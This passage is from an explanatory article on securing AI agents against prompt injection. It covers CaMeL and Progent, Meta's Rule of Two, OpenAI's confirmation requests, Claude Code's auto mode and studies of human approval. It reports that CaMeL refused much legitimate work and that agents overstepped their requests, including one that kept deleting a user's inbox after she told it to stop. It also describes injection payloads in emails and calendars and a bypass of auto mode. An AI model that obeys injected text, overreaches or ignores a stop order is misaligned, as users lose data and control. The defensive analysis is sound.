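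CaMeL achieved its lower figure partly by refusing legitimate work. It blocked 594 of the 1,432 actions that the tasks entitled the agent to take, while Progent blocked 325. The rules also varied more than the code that enforced them. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the test with identical requests, 5% to 8% of Progent's decisions and 2% to 3% of CaMeL's changed from one run to another. An operator who inspects one set of rules therefore can't assume that the next task will get the same ones.

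### Steps that depend on outside text

The actions that a well-written plan permits can still cause harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to email today's schedule to the user's boss. A payload in a calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can change the message, perhaps to ask the boss to approve something. Tools that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. An assistant allowed only to find and move files could still find confidential ones and move them to a public folder.

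Planning in advance works best when the user's request determines which steps to take. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this is true of most requests to an email assistant. A plan can also include a simple choice, such as adding an event to the calendar if an email is a meeting request. An attacker can then send a fake meeting request and get an event added, but can't make the assistant do anything else.

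Other tasks can't be planned this way. An agent repairing a program has to read an error message before it knows what to try next, and an agent handling a customer's complaint has to read the complaint before it knows what the customer wants. If the plan allows for every possible response, it barely restricts the attacker, and if it allows for only a few, the agent will often fail. Narisetty and colleagues say the deepest open problem in this area is which of these tasks can be secured. CaMeL and similar systems currently handle such tasks by asking the user to approve the action.

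## Human approval of high-risk actions: Meta's Rule of Two and Claude Code

Many products without CaMeL's safeguards also ask for the user's approval before an agent runs a command, spends money or sends a message. An agent that asked about every step would save its user little time, so developers have to choose which steps need approval.

### Meta's three properties

A developer can start by looking for paths from outside text to a damaging action, as OpenAI does with its sources and sinks. Meta, the owner of Facebook, reduced this search to a count. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) names three properties that an agent may have:

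- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs, such as email from strangers.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta writes that an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session partway through, it needs supervision, which can be a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

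Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads new messages, searches old ones and sends replies. Because it has all three properties, a spam email could make it collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one property would prevent this theft.

| Property removed | Change to Email-Bot | Why the theft fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | The payload never reaches the model |
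| B | It works in a test environment with no real inbox | It has nothing worth stealing |
| C | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The stolen text doesn't leave |

The first two changes would make Email-Bot nearly useless to someone who wants help with a real inbox. The third is more practical, but one version of it relies on human approval. Meta describes a travel assistant that asks the user to confirm every booking and deposit, and counts it as having only properties A and B. An agent can therefore satisfy the rule even though its safety depends on someone reading the confirmation requests properly. Meta acknowledges that a user "blindly confirming" a warning can make such a design fail.

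An agent may also change its properties during a session. In one of Meta's examples, it browses the web first, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. A payload from the web then can't send internal data out, but it could still damage the internal systems unless the agent also lost the ability to change them.

### Whether two properties are safe

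Meta published the rule with a diagram of three overlapping circles. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the diagram is labeled "Safe" where any two circles overlap and "Danger" where all three do.

Meta drew on Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The trifecta covers only data theft, and Willison welcomed Meta's rule because it also covers agents that can change things. But he found a fault in its diagram. In a comment reproduced in *New prompt injection papers*, he objected that an agent with properties A and C can do harm without access to private data. Suppose a shop has an agent that answers questions on its public forum and can't see customer records. A payload in one question could make the agent post a scammer's link under the shop's name in every discussion. Willison added that an exception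 for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Meta claims less in its text than in its diagram. It says only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and that an agent that follows the rule can still give false information. The shop could also classify its forum as a sensitive system, and the agent would then have all three properties and need supervision. The developer makes that judgement, and may prefer the answer that avoids extra work.

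Developers can also mistakenly believe that an agent lacks one of the three properties. Microsoft's Copilot was supposed to have no way to send data to an outsider, but the EchoLeak attack showed that it did. A team that applies the Rule of Two has to test whether a property is really absent.

### OpenAI's confirmation requests

Meta's rule applies when a developer designs an agent. OpenAI instead has its agents ask the user before taking certain actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The request appears whether or not the agent has read anything suspicious, so it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. But someone who shops with an agent will see a request for every purchase, almost always for something they asked for.

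OpenAI's check on web addresses asks for approval less often, because it is triggered when data is about to be sent out. When ChatGPT asks for confirmation, it shows the user the information the agent would send. OpenAI says these requests are rare because its models refuse to follow most of the attacks it knows of.

A user who sees their own address or salary in such a request has a fair chance of noticing the attack. A request to confirm an email is harder to judge if the email looks like the one the user wanted. OpenAI has not published how often users catch attacks this way, but Anthropic has published much more about its own users.

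### What Claude Code's users approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before editing files or running commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying attention to what they approve.

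The approval rate alone can't prove that. Most of an honest agent's requests are harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is malicious and a reviewer sees 100 a day. An attack appears about once every 100 days on average, and any given 100 days has a 37% chance of containing none. At ten seconds per request, the reviewer reads for nearly 28 hours per attack. Someone who approved everything unread would be right 9,999 times out of 10,000, and might not learn of the one mistake until the damage appeared.

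Users' other choices are better evidence of fatigue. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned approval requests off or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, and 25% of interactive sessions begin with the requests off. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This difference shows that users don't approve everything, but it doesn't measure vigilance, because developers may reject a plan when they would rather do the work differently.

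Other research also finds that people stop reviewing requests carefully when there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of file problems involving agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had set the agent to run without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. The paper warns developers of these tools not to treat repeated approval as a sign of trust.

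### How auto mode decides

Before auto mode, Claude Code users who were tired of permission requests could either run the agent in a sandbox, which needs configuration and interferes with work that requires network access, or turn off all permission checks. Anthropic built auto mode as a compromise, in which a model approves actions instead of the user.

1. Claude Code reads and searches files without any check. It also obeys narrow permissions that the user has granted, but it suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any command.
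2. It edits files inside the project folder without a check, because developers normally keep earlier versions and can review the changes.
3. For everything else, including most commands and web requests, a model makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick decision is to block, the model considers the action again at greater length and makes the final decision.
5. If the action stays blocked, Claude Code looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it returns to asking for approval.

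The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages and files that the agent has read. A payload on a web page therefore can't reach the checking model directly. The model also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so a hijacked agent can't use them to justify a bad action. The drawback is that the checking model can't tell where the details of an action came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the model can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or made it up.

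Anthropic and an independent team each measured how often this check is wrong. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the job were unclear. The table gives both sets of results.

| Actions tested | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | 0.4% | – |
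| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request (Anthropic) | – | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out (Anthropic) | – | 5.7% |
| 160 actions that reached the check (Ji and colleagues) | 31.9% | 70.3% |
| All 253 actions that changed something (Ji and colleagues) | – | 81.0% |

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some work hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the work's history.

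Ji and colleagues don't think their much higher rates contradict Anthropic's, because their tasks were deliberately ambiguous and everyday work is not. But they found a gap in step 2. More than a third of the actions never reached the check because they were edits inside the project folder, and agents sometimes used such edits to do what a command would normally do. A rule based on the type of action can therefore miss a dangerous effect that the agent produces another way.

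Both tests dealt mostly with agents that exceed their instructions, not with agents that an attacker has hijacked. Anthropic later commissioned tests of prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the check's effectiveness, because the average success rate without added safeguards was only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if it covers the same three models. The attacks had also been prepared against an older model, Opus 4.7. OpenAI's coding agent better illustrates what an automatic check can add. In the same test, its own version cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% of attempts to 5.83%.

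Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the results to improve the check, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across attacks Anthropic had seen and attacks it had not. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that later in August, an outside researcher, Rehberger, got past auto mode on Opus 5 in most of a small number of runs. Willison (2026) agreed with Anthropic that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results.

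### A dangerous command among routine ones

When Anthropic first described auto mode, it wrote that the feature was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. For the August post, Anthropic tested whether many people are that careful. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding study with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured, and approving the request did no harm.

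The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue is therefore only part of the explanation, since even testers near the start approved about five dangerous commands in six. Some of the later drop may not be due to fatigue either, because the people who reach fifty requests could be the ones who approve them quickly. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their employer's database. Anthropic also gains if customers accept auto mode, which lets its agent work for longer without interruption. Still, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be due to chance, and testers would have to be extremely indifferent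 for that to explain all of it.

Anthropic also compared sessions on real projects that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. It still tells users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

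### Where the person stands in the sequence

A person could also review whatever an automatic filter lets through. If the filter misses 5% of attacks and the person misses 30% of those, then

0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015,

so 1.5% of attacks get through. As with two filters in a row, the 30% has to be measured on attacks that got past the first check, not on all attacks.

Anthropic's experiment shows how far the two rates can differ. The following table of the 1,053 dangerous commands is derived from its published totals.

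| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers missed 86.4% of all the commands, but 94.8% (110 of 116) of those that auto mode allowed. If they had reviewed everything auto mode let through, they would have stopped six more commands and lowered the combined miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. The gain is small partly because these testers caught so few commands overall. A reviewer who missed only 30% of the commands that auto mode allowed would have lowered the combined rate to 3.3%.

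Auto mode doesn't use people this way. Whatever the check allows runs immediately, and the user hears mainly about actions that it has blocked. That spares the user thousands of harmless requests, but a mistaken approval now undoes the filter's work. Suppose a filter stops 95% of attacks and asks a person about each one, and the person approves 30% of them. Then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.335,

and about a third of all attacks get through, although the filter and the person are exactly as good as before. People might well be more careful after a warning. For the worst actions, a developer can avoid the question by not offering approval at all. In auto mode, Anthropic's check is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to outsiders, so a user who really wants to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

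### Confident reviewers and missed defects

The testers in Anthropic's experiment had to notice one bad command among many. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave people more time and a more explicit duty to check. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests didn't reveal. The instructions warned that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

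Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would have caught few of the mistakes. Time taken was more informative than confidence. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, although part of that difference must be the time needed for the repair.

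Programming skill mattered too. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57.1%, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Some tasks contained an obvious defect that made the tests fail. When a task with a hidden defect came immediately after one of these, participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases. With one correct task in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The samples are small, but the results suggest that noticing a problem makes people more careful only briefly. A reviewer who sees a real attack once every hundred days would lose that extra care long before the next one.

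People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which tested 113 participants from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping, and saw plain descriptions of its actions instead of technical commands. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Yan compared three ways of deciding which actions to ask the user about.

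| Who decides when to ask | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, since the assistant asks about every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model that reviews each action | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user, through rules set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People who had to approve every action blocked more than half of the unrequested ones and still allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. How often they blocked an unrequested action varied with how harmful it looked. Only 21% approved a public post about the user's travels, but 88% approved a phone call to the airport.

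Quick review probably can't do much better than this, because reviewers should have refused more than a third of the actions. When attacks are as rare as one in 10,000, people have far less reason to stay alert. The assistant was also exceeding its instructions on its own, whereas an attacker would try to make the action look like part of the task.

Cutting the number of requests did not improve people's decisions. Users who set rules in advance could allow each type of action, forbid it, or choose to be asked about it, and they chose to be asked in 114 of 140 cases. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these users joined the study later and were not randomly assigned, so the comparison is imperfect. Users may have approved so many of these actions because they felt that setting rules had already dealt with the risk.

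*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from that of *BrowseSafe++*) tested four ways of supervising agents on live websites, using 48 participants. Plan-based methods reduced how often agents did something problematic, but didn't similarly improve people's ability to step in once a problem was visible. They helped mainly by leaving people fewer problems to catch, as do designs that fix an agent's steps in advance.

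All these results come from tasks that researchers set. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures, so they may not predict how people review their own agents at work. People could be more careful when the stakes are real or less careful when they have deadlines.

### Requests worth reading

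A useful approval system asks about few actions, but the developer has to choose the right ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that sending too many actions to a tired person can reduce safety. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), fewer requests helped only if the remaining ones were the ones that mattered. Suppose the reviewer who sees 100 requests a day is instead asked about only one action a day, and that the system's choices include every malicious action. The reviewer still sees an attack about once in 100 days, but can spend ten minutes on each request instead of ten seconds.

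Even ten minutes of review won't help if the request doesn't explain what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 reports to requests that showed a command without its effect on the user's files. A short command can start a long script, and whoever approves the command approves everything in the script. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed existing designs and found that most requests in real products show one line of raw command text, the least informative form. A plan, or a comparison of a file before and after the change, gives the reviewer much more information.

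The reviewer also needs to know where the details of a request came from. In the banking task from AgentDojo, a request to raise the rent from 1,100 to 1,250 looks routine. If the request also shows that the new amount comes from a document outsiders could have written, the user has a reason to check the lease or call the landlord. CaMeL's tags record this information, so a program could add it to the request automatically. An attacker can sometimes make the approval request misleading, so ordinary code should take the recipient, amount and source directly from the action that is about to run.

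The agent must ask for approval before it acts, and it must be unable to continue without an answer. Manus warned its user only after the attacker's code had run. Yan opens with the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. A program that held back the delete command until she approved it would not have depended on the model following her instructions.

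Pausing for approval is most useful before an action that nobody can undo. The developer can let the agent make an edit if the old version is kept and can be restored with one click, but an email or a bank transfer may be impossible to recall. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that each request show whether the action can be undone, to help people decide where to focus. Delaying an action can serve the same purpose as asking for approval, for example by holding a payment to a new recipient until the next morning.

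The reviewer has to be able to judge the request, which may take knowledge that no filter has. An employee who receives an email like the one about the restructuring knows whether they attended the meeting it mentions. A temporary worker covering that employee's inbox doesn't know, and would probably approve the request because it looks normal. The reviewer also needs time and permission to refuse. If no such person is available, a fixed permission setting that blocks the action protects the organisation better than asking someone who will approve it anyway.
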